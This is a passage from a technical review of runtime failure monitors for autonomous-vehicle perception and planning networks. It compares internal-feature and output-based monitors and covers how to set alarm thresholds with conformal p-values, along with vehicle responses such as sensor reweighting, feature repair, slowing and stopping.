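These AUROCs don't show that Layer Feature Attention is better than TRIM, because finding boxes in an image is a different task from placing objects in 3D, and the error rule here covers the whole image instead of a corridor. On BDD100K, the confidences score higher than the last layer with both detectors and come within 0.016 of the four-layer monitor, so most of the apparent value of internal features on KITTI disappears on the more varied dataset.

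Much of the remaining gain comes from using several layers. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, the last layer alone scores 0.793, plain averaging of the four vectors scores 0.820, and attention scores 0.842. The attention layer gave the most weight to the second of the four depths on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, so the best layer for one dataset may not suit another.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss more error frames at the chosen threshold. With DETR on KITTI, the four-layer monitor missed 21% of error frames, while the last-layer monitor missed 6%. Some false alarms came from faulty labels. In one image, the detector correctly found distant vehicles that the annotators had left out.

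### Testing whether internal features add anything

Neither study compared internal features with a strong monitor of the network's outputs. Advani and colleagues did so in September 2026 for two camera-based networks. They trained one monitor on internal features and another on information available outside the network, then added the internal features to the second monitor and measured the change. The last step is useful because a monitor that scores lower than another can still use information the other lacks.

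For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure if the mean Chamfer distance between predicted lanes and their matched real lanes exceeded 0.5 m. Chamfer distance is the average distance between two lines, measured in both directions. The comparison covered lanes within 25 m of the car, and the test used 4,439 frames.

| Information | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features | Novelty score | 0.679 |
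| BEV features | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Camera features | Trained probe | 0.753 |
| BEV features | Trained probe | 0.773 |
| Camera and BEV features | Trained probe | 0.780 |
| Raw shapes of predicted lanes | Trained network | 0.809 |
| 167 measurements of predicted lanes | Trained network | 0.825 |
| 167 measurements plus camera and BEV features | Trained network | 0.811 |

The 167 measurements include the network's confidence, the length and curvature of the lanes, how much their width varies, and whether two predicted lanes nearly coincide. Errors in a predicted map are often apparent from the map alone, for instance when a lane narrows to a point. In such cases the monitor can detect the error without using any internal features.

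Advani and colleagues estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew recordings at random with replacement, computed the change in AUROC, and repeated this 2,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. They drew whole recordings rather than single frames because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate evidence.

| How they added the internal features | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
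|---|---|---|
| As extra inputs | −0.014 | −0.035 to 0.008 |
| As extra inputs, over five pairs of training runs | +0.006 | −0.016 to 0.027 |
| By combining the scores of two finished monitors | +0.007 | −0.002 to 0.015 |

All three intervals include zero. They make a gain of more than about 0.03 from the internal features unlikely for monitors of this type, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The practical effect was also tiny. When the monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.86% of the remaining frames were failures without the internal features and 32.78% with them.

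The other network, VAD, plans the car's path directly from camera images. The internal monitor read the 512 numbers from which VAD computes the path. The external monitor received only 24 numbers: the driving command (such as "turn left"), the car's motion, and six planned positions over three seconds. The table shows AUROC on nuScenes for six definitions of failure. The first four compare the plan fully or partly with what the human driver did.

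| Failure | Internal features | External information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from driver's path over 2 m, or new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Average distance from driver's path over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to the side of driver's path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
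| Plan touches road edge, driver's path does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

A weaker external monitor would have reversed the conclusion. On the first failure, a monitor using only the car's motion and the command scores 0.753, and one using only the planned path and the command scores 0.815, both below the internal features. A monitor using all three inputs scores 0.900.

Predicting the distance failures is partly circular, because the planned path is both an input to the external monitor and part of the label. The last two rows address this by using labels that depend on the positions of road users and road edges, which the external monitor never receives. The internal features still gave no clear advantage. For VAD, Advani and colleagues plot the intervals without printing their values, and report no statistically clear gain from adding the internal features. Of the last two rows, only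 the road-edge row has a published AUROC for internal and external information combined.

### High scores from easy distinctions

The score for direction errors is 0.910, but the driving command alone scores 0.795. Direction errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can do well just by recognising turns. On strongly curved paths, where most of these errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance.

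Suppose 2% of 800 straight frames and 40% of 200 turning frames are failures. A monitor that outputs 0 for straight frames and 1 for turning frames can't tell which turning frames are failures. It still has an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half, because about 83% of failures are turning frames, compared with 13% of non-failures.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same effect in software agents. Across all tasks pooled together, run length predicted failure better than the best probe of internal features. Among repeated attempts at a single task, run length had an AUROC of only 0.50.

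Traffic density may raise a perception monitor's score in the same way. If TRIM mainly estimates how many objects are ahead, its AUROC will be above 0.5 even if it can't detect which crowded frames contain a miss. Measuring AUROC separately for frames with one, two or five road users in the corridor would test this. A monitor that recognises difficult situations can still help a car slow down in them, but it provides little reason to trust one crowded frame over another.

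### Reasons to read internal features anyway

Advani and colleagues used small networks on compressed features, which limits what their comparison can show. A network computes its output from its internal features, $y = \Psi(z)$, so the complete features contain all the information in the output. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, for any error label $E$

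$$I(E; z) \ge I\big(E; \Psi(z)\big)$$

When a LaneSegNet probe scores below an output monitor, either compression removed the missing information or the probe failed to extract it. The network has already learned to turn features into lanes, and a small probe would have to relearn much of that from limited data.

A stronger probe may do better. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025) also monitored VAD on nuScenes for plans that come within 1 m of another road user. Their monitor used attention to relate the plan's internal features to those of up to 100 other road users. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for Advani and colleagues. The probe's design may explain only part of the gap, because the two studies labeled failures differently (7.7% of frames were failures in one and 12.8% in the other).

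Xiong and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on four planners, adding the predicted positions of other road users to a monitor of internal features. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.08, and every interval lay above zero. The outputs therefore contributed information that the probe did not extract from the internal features. The researchers did not train a monitor on outputs alone, so their results can't show whether internal features add information beyond the outputs.

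Missed objects are the best reason to monitor a detector's internal features, because the feature map may still contain a weak response where the detector outputs no box. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) trained a network to pick out missed traffic signs among strong responses in a sign detector's feature maps. The network beat two other methods on Belgian and German data, including images with simulated fog and rain. The audit of LaneSegNet could not test this advantage because its error measure ignores missed lanes.

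Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the planner study involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the monitor of internal features caught 43% to 52% of these collisions for three of the planners, compared with 57% to 66% of collisions with detected objects. For the fourth, UniAD, it caught 12.5%, probably because UniAD passes on only the objects it is tracking.

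Some of the missed objects may also have appeared in the output as low-confidence boxes. The study counted an object as detected only if its box had a confidence of at least 0.2, but the version with predicted positions could also use boxes below that threshold from VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. For those three planners, adding the positions improved the ranking of collisions with undetected objects, with AUROC rising from 0.82 to 0.92 for VAD. An output monitor should therefore receive the low-confidence boxes that the driving software normally discards.

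Internal features could give a monitor a greater advantage on sensor faults than on ordinary errors, but Advani and colleagues tested neither faults nor networks that fuse cameras with LiDAR. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) removed 90% of the LiDAR points from some frames. The LiDAR-only detector then missed almost every object, and adding a clean camera recovered some of them. When a detector outputs few boxes, the road could be empty or the LiDAR could have lost most of its points, and features from the LiDAR branch might distinguish the two. A simple count of LiDAR points would also distinguish them, so a fair comparison should include it. Internal features are more likely to be useful for faults that leave such counts normal, such as a camera rotated by one degree.

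Evidence from robotics also favors internal features. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) compared failure monitors on 600 runs of robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The monitors that read internal features performed best. The driving evidence has a further gap because the audit tested VAD in open loop, meaning its plans never controlled the car. The audit therefore could not show what would happen after a plan passed close to another vehicle or after a monitor raised an alarm.

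A trained monitor learns only from errors in its training data, so even with better inputs it may give a low score to a new fault that looks clearly different from that data. Xiong and colleagues found that the internal features of different drives formed separate clusters, and they warn that a monitor may do worse on unfamiliar drives. This is a reason to keep a novelty score alongside a trained monitor, even though the monitor ranks known errors better.

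### A procedure for a fusion network

Developers can adapt the comparison by Advani and colleagues into a test to run on their own network before they commit to an internal monitor.

1. **Freeze the network and define the errors.** Use at least two labels, one of them for missed objects in the vehicle's path. Include a label that depends on information the output monitor doesn't have, such as the true position of the road edge.

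2. **Split the data by drive.** Train the monitor on drives that the perception network never trained on, and reserve others for the final test. Add recordings with known sensor faults, including misalignment and time offsets, and keep their results separate from those for ordinary driving.

3. **Build a strong external monitor.** Give it all boxes, including weak ones, with their sizes, positions and confidences, and changes over the last few frames. Add the vehicle's speed and steering, and basic sensor measurements such as image brightness and the number of LiDAR points. Spend as much effort on tuning it as on the internal monitor.

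4. **Add the internal features.** Train the same type of network with and without them on identical frames. For a fusion network, include features from each branch and the agreement scores from the previous section. Also try combining two finished scores, because hundreds of extra inputs can make a small network worse even when some of them are useful.

5. **Measure the difference across drives.** For each bootstrap draw $b$, compute
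$$\Delta_b = M_b(o, z) - M_b(o)$$
where $o$ is the external information, $z$ the internal features and $M$ the chosen measure. AUROC is suitable for a first comparison, but the final choice should use the false alarm rate at the recall the vehicle needs. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

6. **Set the smallest useful gain in advance.** A team might require two percentage points fewer false alarms at 90% recall. If the whole interval exceeds that gain, the internal features are worth having. If it all lies below, they aren't, and if it straddles the limit, the team needs more drives. The first LaneSegNet interval extends about 0.021 to either side of its middle, so resolving a gain of 0.01 would take more than four times as many independent recordings.

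7. **Compare like with like.** Repeat the measurement within turns, straight roads, day, night and similar numbers of road users, and for each sensor fault. A gain that appears only in the pooled data may come from recognising difficult situations.

The team has to repeat the test each time it retrains the perception network, and retraining can also change what the internal features mean. An external monitor also needs retesting, but its inputs keep the same units from one version to the next. If the two perform equally well, the external monitor is therefore easier to maintain.

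## Setting the alarm threshold and the response

Every monitor produces a score, and a team has to choose what score triggers an alarm and how the vehicle responds. These choices depend on each other, because the team can accept many false alarms if each one slows the vehicle slightly, but very few if each one stops it.

### Choosing a limit on held-out drives

Engineers set the alarm threshold using recordings that were not used to train the perception network or the monitor. They should again split the data by drive rather than by frame, because near-identical frames on both sides of the split would make the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms.

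A quantile rule needs only failure-free frames. Engineers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the frames' scores, say 1%, lies above it. This fixes the false alarm rate but not recall. A recall rule needs labelled failures and uses the highest threshold that still flags a chosen share of them, say 95%, without controlling the false alarm rate.

A round number such as 0.5 is a poor alarm threshold, even for a monitor that outputs values between 0 and 1. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the best version of TRIM, their monitor for missed objects, three times with different random seeds. The AUROC hardly changed, but at a threshold of 0.5, recall averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs. The three monitors ranked frames about equally well, but their scores were on different scales. A team therefore has to reset the threshold after each retraining.

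Labelled failures are scarce, which makes high recall hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a monitor must catch 59 out of 59 independent failures, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Ten frames in which the detector misses the same parked truck count as little more than one failure.

### Checking each kind of weather and road

A threshold that works on average can fail in one kind of weather. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) found this for a closely related threshold, the confidence above which a camera detector keeps a box. They allowed the detector to miss 20% of objects. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept misses at about 19%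 in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

Night driving was much harder. On BDD100K, a threshold that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Bringing the miss rate back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image, too many for a planner to use. When meeting a target in one condition produces this many false boxes, the team needs a better detector or has to exclude that condition from the ODD.

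Separate limits work only if the vehicle can detect which condition it is in. A clock and a rain sensor help, but Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators did not isolate fog. If the condition is uncertain, the vehicle can use the lowest of the possible limits, but this causes more false alarms. Separate limits also leave less calibration data for each condition. With four kinds of weather and three kinds of road, 200 drives average about 17 per combination.

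### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn any score into a number with a known false alarm rate, without assuming that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the method in detail. For a score $s$ that is high when a frame is unusual, and $n$ calibration scores $s_i$ from normal frames,

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

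Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and four of them are at least as high as the new one. Then $p$ is 5/1000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when $p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, and for a new normal frame

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

This holds if the new frame and the calibration frames are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time.

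The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a useless monitor that outputs random numbers satisfies it. The value $p$ is not the probability that a frame is normal. With $n$ calibration scores, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 scores.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a team has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as the team uses it. With 999 independent scores and $\alpha$ at 1%, about one team in ten would get a limit whose true false alarm rate exceeds 1.4%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter rule based on the true rate's beta distribution. The monitor would keep the true rate below 1% with 90% probability if it raised an alarm only when at most five calibration scores,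 instead of nine, were at least as high as the new one. The true rate then averages 0.6%, and the monitor loses some recall.

Engineers can also calibrate on failures to guarantee a minimum recall, but this does not limit false alarms. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors for unsafe trajectories in the CARLA simulator and kept all versions of a scenario on the same side of the data split. One variant flagged nearly every unsafe frame, but also at least 95.6% of the safe ones.

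### Dependent frames and changed conditions

Frames from one drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other drives, so they are not exchangeable with frames from a new drive. Suppose scores are Gaussian, with half of their variance coming from differences between drives and half from differences between frames within a drive. A team takes 999 frames from a single drive and sets a limit that only 1% of them exceed. On new drives, the false alarm rate averages about 9%, because the limit was based on only one drive. Adding frames from other drives would bring the average closer to 1%, but adding more from the same drive would not.

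*Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026), a study of traction loss in racing cars, reports that its conformal detector flagged 15% to 30% of the data. It recommends calibration methods designed for sequences correlated in time. The study covered only 14 incidents from one race, so it provides little evidence about recall.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the distribution changes. After the first snowfall, a move to another city or a change of LiDAR, the old scores no longer describe normal driving, and the monitor may repeatedly flag harmless frames. The scoring rule must also stay fixed, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out, so a monitor that keeps learning from recent drives loses the guarantee. Some methods give more weight to calibration data that resemble current conditions, but Taylor and colleagues note that the remaining error depends on the distance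 between the two distributions, which is unknown in practice.

Treating each drive as one sample avoids dependence between frames of the same drive. Engineers keep only the highest score among the failure-free frames of each calibration drive and compute p-values from these maxima. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) similarly calibrates on the largest deviation in each successful robot run. This limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm, though only approximately for tasks absent from the calibration data.

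With 99 calibration drives and $\alpha$ at 5%, the limit is the fifth-highest maximum, and on average at most 5% of similar new drives will contain a false alarm. That allows about one drive with false alarms in 20 hours if each drive lasts an hour, but nine scenes with false alarms every hour if each drive is a 20-second nuScenes scene. Longer drives give a more useful guarantee, but they also have higher maxima, which raise the limit and make the monitor miss more failures.

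### How many alarms are right

A high recall target produces many false alarms on TRIM's test set, which has 918 frames with an error and 5,101 without. At 95% recall, the monitor flags $0.95 \times 918 = 872$ of the error frames. Its false alarm rate is then 75.9%, so it also flags $0.759 \times 5{,}101 = 3{,}872$ error-free frames, and 18% of its 4,744 alarms are correct.

| Recall | Error frames flagged | Error-free frames flagged | Share of all frames flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
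|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 79% | 18% |

Flagging frames at random would be right 15% of the time, so an alarm at 95% recall adds very little information. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 46 of the 1,275 unflagged frames (3.6%) contain an error. However, unflagged frames make up just a fifth of the total.

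These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Yatbaz and colleagues chose the threshold for each recall level on the test frames. A threshold set beforehand on other drives would give a different recall. If errors occurred in 1.5% of frames instead of 15%, only about 3% of the alarms at 50% recall would be correct.

### False alarms per hour

A false alarm rate that looks low per frame can still mean frequent alarms for a passenger. At ten frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm chance of 1 in 1,000 per frame, far below TRIM's, gives 36 false alarms an hour.

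A common remedy is a persistence rule, which makes the vehicle respond only after several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving. But the cause of a false alarm, such as an unusual bridge, usually remains in view. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 36 false alarms an hour then form 3.6 runs with an average length of ten frames, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. The rule therefore leaves 2.9 false responses an hour, compared with 3.6 if the vehicle responded to every run.

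Persistence rules also delay alarms for real failures and can miss some failures. If the monitor flags each frame of a real failure independently with a probability of 80%, it flags all of three given frames only 51% of the time. Requiring only two flags out of three raises the probability of an alarm to 90%.

Instead of counting alarms, a monitor can accumulate evidence from the p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that a detector based on single p-values can raise too many false alarms. They combine the last $N$ values in a quantity called a martingale:

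$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-N+1}^{t} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten frames with $p=0.5$ give a total of 0.03. If four of the ten have $p=0.01$ instead, the total is 78, so evidence can build up even when the small p-values are not consecutive.

This method also fails when frames are dependent. Ten frames with $p=0.1$ give $M_t = 98$, more than the sequence with four very unusual frames. Ten values that small would be almost impossible among independent normal frames, but they occur about one time in ten on a harmless street where the score barely changes from frame to frame. Koutsoukos acknowledges in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that sensor inputs are correlated in time and that the p-values in the window may therefore be dependent.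 The limit on $M_t$ has to come from recorded drives because it can't be derived from the formula.

Using the same calibration set for every frame is a smaller concern. Bates and colleagues proved that this makes the p-values slightly dependent even when the frames are independent. With three times as many test frames as calibration frames, a 5% test using Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, has a calculated false-alarm rate of 20.5%. The same calculation gives 5.1% for a window of ten frames and 1,000 calibration frames.

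### The time available before a hazard

Three alarms in a row at ten frames per second add 0.2 seconds to the time the monitor needs for one. Whether that matters depends on how soon the car has to brake. For a stationary object at distance $D$, a car at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ has

$$t = \frac{D - v^2/(2a)}{v}$$

seconds left before it must start braking. The table uses an object 50 m ahead, the far end of the corridor in which TRIM looks for missed objects.

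| Speed | Hard braking, 6 m/s² | Gentle braking, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.3 s | 4.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 80 km/h | 0.4 s | Too late |
| 100 km/h | Too late | Too late |

The combined delays of the sensors, the network, the monitor and the build-up of brake pressure have to fit into this time. ISO 26262 defines a similar limit, the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault may last before it causes a hazard. A delay of 0.2 seconds is minor at 50 km/h but takes up half of the margin at 80 km/h. In simulated emergency-braking tests with heavier rain than in the training data, Cai and Koutsoukos report a detection delay of less than one second. At 100 km/h, the top of their range of initial speeds, a car travels up to 28 m in that time.

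Dirt that builds up on a lens over several minutes leaves time to average the score over many frames, but a missed pedestrian does not. A vehicle can therefore run two rules at once, one that raises the alarm when the score stays above a low limit for several seconds and one that raises it as soon as the score exceeds a high limit.

### Matching the limit to the response

Different responses need different limits. Taylor and colleagues set their detector's threshold with a cost ratio $\lambda$, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object, and the same reasoning works for a monitor. If a frame contains an error with probability $p_e$, staying silent costs $\lambda p_e$ on average and raising an alarm costs $1-p_e$. The alarm is the better choice when

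$$p_e \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If a team would accept 50 unnecessary small reductions in speed to catch one error, it should slow the car when the probability of an error reaches 2%. If it would accept only one unnecessary emergency stop per error caught, it should stop the car at 50%. At 50% recall, 27% of TRIM's alarms are correct, which means 2.7 false alarms for each error caught. On average, these alarms could justify slowing down but not an emergency stop. The rule requires accurate probabilities, so the team must first recalibrate any monitor trained with extra weight on errors, using data with a realistic share of errors.

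### Reweighting or dropping a sensor

The mildest response reduces the faulty sensor's influence inside the network and leaves the driving unchanged. A network has to learn to make this adjustment in training, as BEVFusion's collapse without LiDAR shows.

Grace-BEV, which *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* introduced in May 2026, builds the camera grid in two ways. One path uses LiDAR to guide the depth estimate, and the other uses only the images. A small network reads the average and maximum of each LiDAR channel and computes a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

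$$F_{img} = \alpha\,F_{guided} + (1-\alpha)\,F_{images}$$

A second gate then rescales every element of the combined camera and LiDAR features before they reach the head. Training begins with the camera path alone. The later phases remove the LiDAR from 25% of examples and the camera from another 25%.

The table shows mAP on nuScenes for BEVFusion with and without these additions.

| Condition | BEVFusion | With Grace-BEV |
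|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| LiDAR missing | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| LiDAR with a limited field of view | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| All cameras missing | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Fog, strongest of 5 levels | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Snow, strongest of 5 levels | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The additions take almost no extra time (40.81 ms per frame, compared with 40.76). Removing sensors at random during training is not enough by itself. BEVFusion trained that way scored 12.1 without LiDAR, and its clean score fell to 56.1.

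If the LiDAR fails completely, however, Grace-BEV has little advantage over a monitor that detects the loss and switches to the camera-only detector from the first training phase, which scores 32.6 mAP. Grace-BEV is more valuable for partial faults, where the remaining LiDAR data still help. In heavy snow both sensors fail, and reweighting cannot recover the missing information.

Reliability-aware fusion (*RAF*; Park, Jeong and Yoon, July 2026) works at a finer scale. It adds a camera to a frozen detector that already combines LiDAR and radar. A small network predicts a reliability $R$ between 0 and 1 for each location in the image features, and the detector multiplies the features there by $0.2 + 0.8R$, so features at a location with $R = 0$ keep a fifth of their strength.

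Nobody has labels for the reliability of each pixel, so Park and colleagues label whole images as clean, mixed or fully covered by snow, rain or fog. They train two projections to make camera features match the LiDAR and radar features in clean images and differ from them in covered ones. They use the degree of match as the training target for $R$. At run time the network computes $R$ from the camera features alone.

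They tested the method on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in actual bad weather. The table gives the average precision (AP) for cars in the bird's-eye view, using L4DR, a detector that combines LiDAR and radar.

| Camera image | No camera | Plain camera fusion | Reliability-aware fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

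When the camera is fully covered, plain fusion does worse than using no camera, and the reliability map removes that loss. The benefit is largest for partly covered images, where switching off the whole camera would discard useful evidence. The gate needed supervision, because when it learned only from the detection task, overall AP fell to 76.4, compared with 78.6 for plain fusion and 82.0 for the full method. The method estimates reliability only for the camera, and Park and colleagues leave LiDAR and radar to future work.

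### Repairing the features

A network can also try to correct damaged features. Thai and colleagues published Boundary Feature Repair in September 2026 for sensors that still deliver data but deliver it corrupted. It leaves the finished detector frozen and adds small modules just before the fusion step. For camera features $C$, the module $R$ computes a correction, and the detector receives

$$C' = C + \gamma\,R(C)$$

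where $\gamma$ holds one learned factor per channel. Every factor starts at zero, so at first the detector behaves exactly as before. Training on artificially corrupted data then adjusts only the new modules. A similar module for LiDAR mixes in alternative versions of the features.

On KITTI-C, the two modules together raised the car AP of Focals Conv-F from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. Average AP over all 20 corruptions rose from 73.7 to 77.0, while AP on clean data stayed at about 86. The repair added 3.5 ms to the original 43.5 ms runtime.

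Gains were much smaller on MoME, a nuScenes detector already designed for sensor failures. Its average mAP over six failures rose from 57.0 to 57.5, while its clean score fell from 71.2 to 70.7. It did slightly worse than before with the LiDAR removed. Repair therefore suits detectors with little built-in protection against sensor failures and sensors that still provide some useful data. Even then, the repaired Focals Conv-F loses 36% of its clean AP in snow, so the car should not drive as if the sensor had recovered.

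### Slowing, handing over and stopping

Slowing down helps against almost any perception fault, even when the monitor can't identify the faulty sensor, because it leaves more time to react. In the braking table, slowing from 80 to 50 km/h raises the margin at 50 m from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds with hard braking. A false alarm does little harm if the car slows gradually, but sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The score for returning to normal speed should be lower than the score for slowing down, or the car will alternately brake and accelerate when the score stays near the threshold.

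Handing over to the driver suits faults that leave plenty of time, such as gradually thickening fog. A driver who has been reading typically needs several seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, which is longer than the 2.4 seconds available at 50 km/h. The car must therefore slow down while it waits, and it needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond. Drivers also learn to ignore the request if false alarms are frequent.

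Stopping in a safe place is the strongest response. To reach the hard shoulder, the car has to change lanes using the perception system that the monitor has flagged. This is possible if a separate detector or an unaffected sensor can still find free space. Otherwise the car may have to brake in its own lane, which can be dangerous on a motorway. Triggering a stop needs a very low false alarm rate or confirmation from another source.

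### Faults that adaptation hides

Reweighting and repair can keep the output plausible while the vehicle loses its safety margin. Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV still outputs boxes in the usual format, but its mAP drops from 68 to 33. A planner that receives only those boxes will continue at full speed.

The network's own gates cannot replace an alarm. In Grace-BEV, the average gate value $\alpha$ falls from 0.81 to about 0.49 when the LiDAR is lost, but the values of $\alpha$ on clean and badly degraded data overlap considerably. The paper describes this weight as a way to mix the inputs, not as a calibrated estimate of the LiDAR's reliability.

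A monitor should read each branch's features before any repair or gating, because those steps make the features look more normal. The size of the repair may be a useful additional score. Thai and colleagues measured camera corrections of about 4% of the feature size on clean images, 16% under Gaussian noise and 19% under impulse noise. They did not test the size as an alarm, so a team would have to calibrate it on held-out drives like any other score.

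The vehicle should report a fault whenever it drops a sensor, or when a weight or repair stays outside its normal range for several seconds, even if the detected boxes still look right. It should then limit its speed to what the degraded network can support and request cleaning or servicing. Calibration faults need a separate check. Reliability-aware fusion tolerates small alignment errors because, during training, it searches a 5-by-5 window of feature locations for the best match between the sensors. But at run time its reliability map depends only on the camera features, so a sharp image from a camera that has rotated by one degree would probably still count as reliable.

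## Testing whether the monitor makes the system safer

A monitor with a carefully set threshold may still prevent no accidents. To prevent one, it has to raise the alarm on a frame where the network makes an error that could cause harm, and do so early enough for the vehicle's response to help. Many published tests measure only whether the monitor's score separates familiar from unfamiliar data.

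Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a classifier's errors a monitor can miss even when it detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly. They mixed ordinary test pictures with unfamiliar ones, which showed new classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or came from an attack. They then simulated a detector that flags every unfamiliar picture and no ordinary one, so its AUROC for that task is 1. In most tests with new classes, this detector missed over 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary pictures. It missed more in the tests with altered pictures and attacks.

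Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data raises needless alarms, because a network can still classify unfamiliar data correctly. One increase in brightness lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. If the brightened pictures count as unfamiliar, four in five alarms on them are false. The ranking of monitors also depended on the task, as a box monitor had the highest recall of six methods for finding errors but not for finding unfamiliar pictures.

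### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The same researchers proposed three measures that describe a monitor's effect on the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from two scores for what happens after each frame $x_i$. The safety return $R^S$ is high if nothing dangerous follows, and the mission return $R^M$ is high if the vehicle makes progress. With $f$ for the network, $m$ for the monitor and $f^*$ for an imaginary network that is always right,

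$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[R^S_{f,m}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\big]$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\big]$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\big]$$

Safety gain (SG) is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the danger that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful operation lost to the monitor's alarms. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger without a monitor, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same frames.

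The simplest version of this test assumes that every error is equally dangerous and that an alarm always prevents the harm. Safety gain is then the share of all frames with an error and an alarm, residual hazard is the share with an error but no alarm, and availability cost is the share with an alarm but no error.

| Frames | Network's result | Harm if the car relies on it | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
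| 1 to 5 | Right | 0 | No |
| 6 and 7 | Right | 0 | Yes |
| 8 and 9 | Misses a parked car far ahead | 0.1 each | Yes |
| 10 | Misses a pedestrian 8 m ahead | 1 | No |

Counting frames gives $SG = 2/10 = 0.2$, $RH = 1/10 = 0.1$ and $AC = 2/10 = 0.2$, with the monitor catching two of three errors. Weighting the errors by harm gives $SG = 0.2/10 = 0.02$ and $RH = 1/10 = 0.1$, so the monitor removes only a sixth of the harm. If every alarm also makes the car brake hard, and each braking adds an expected harm of 0.1 from a rear-end collision, the four alarms add 0.4. Safety gain then falls to −0.02 and residual hazard rises to 0.14, which means the monitor makes the car more dangerous.

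### From frames to accidents

Counting errors and counting accidents also gave different results in a driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with a camera detector. The monitor checked image contrast and looked for detection boxes that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car at once. The test had 53 runs of 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image fault.

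| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and frames in which the car moves | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

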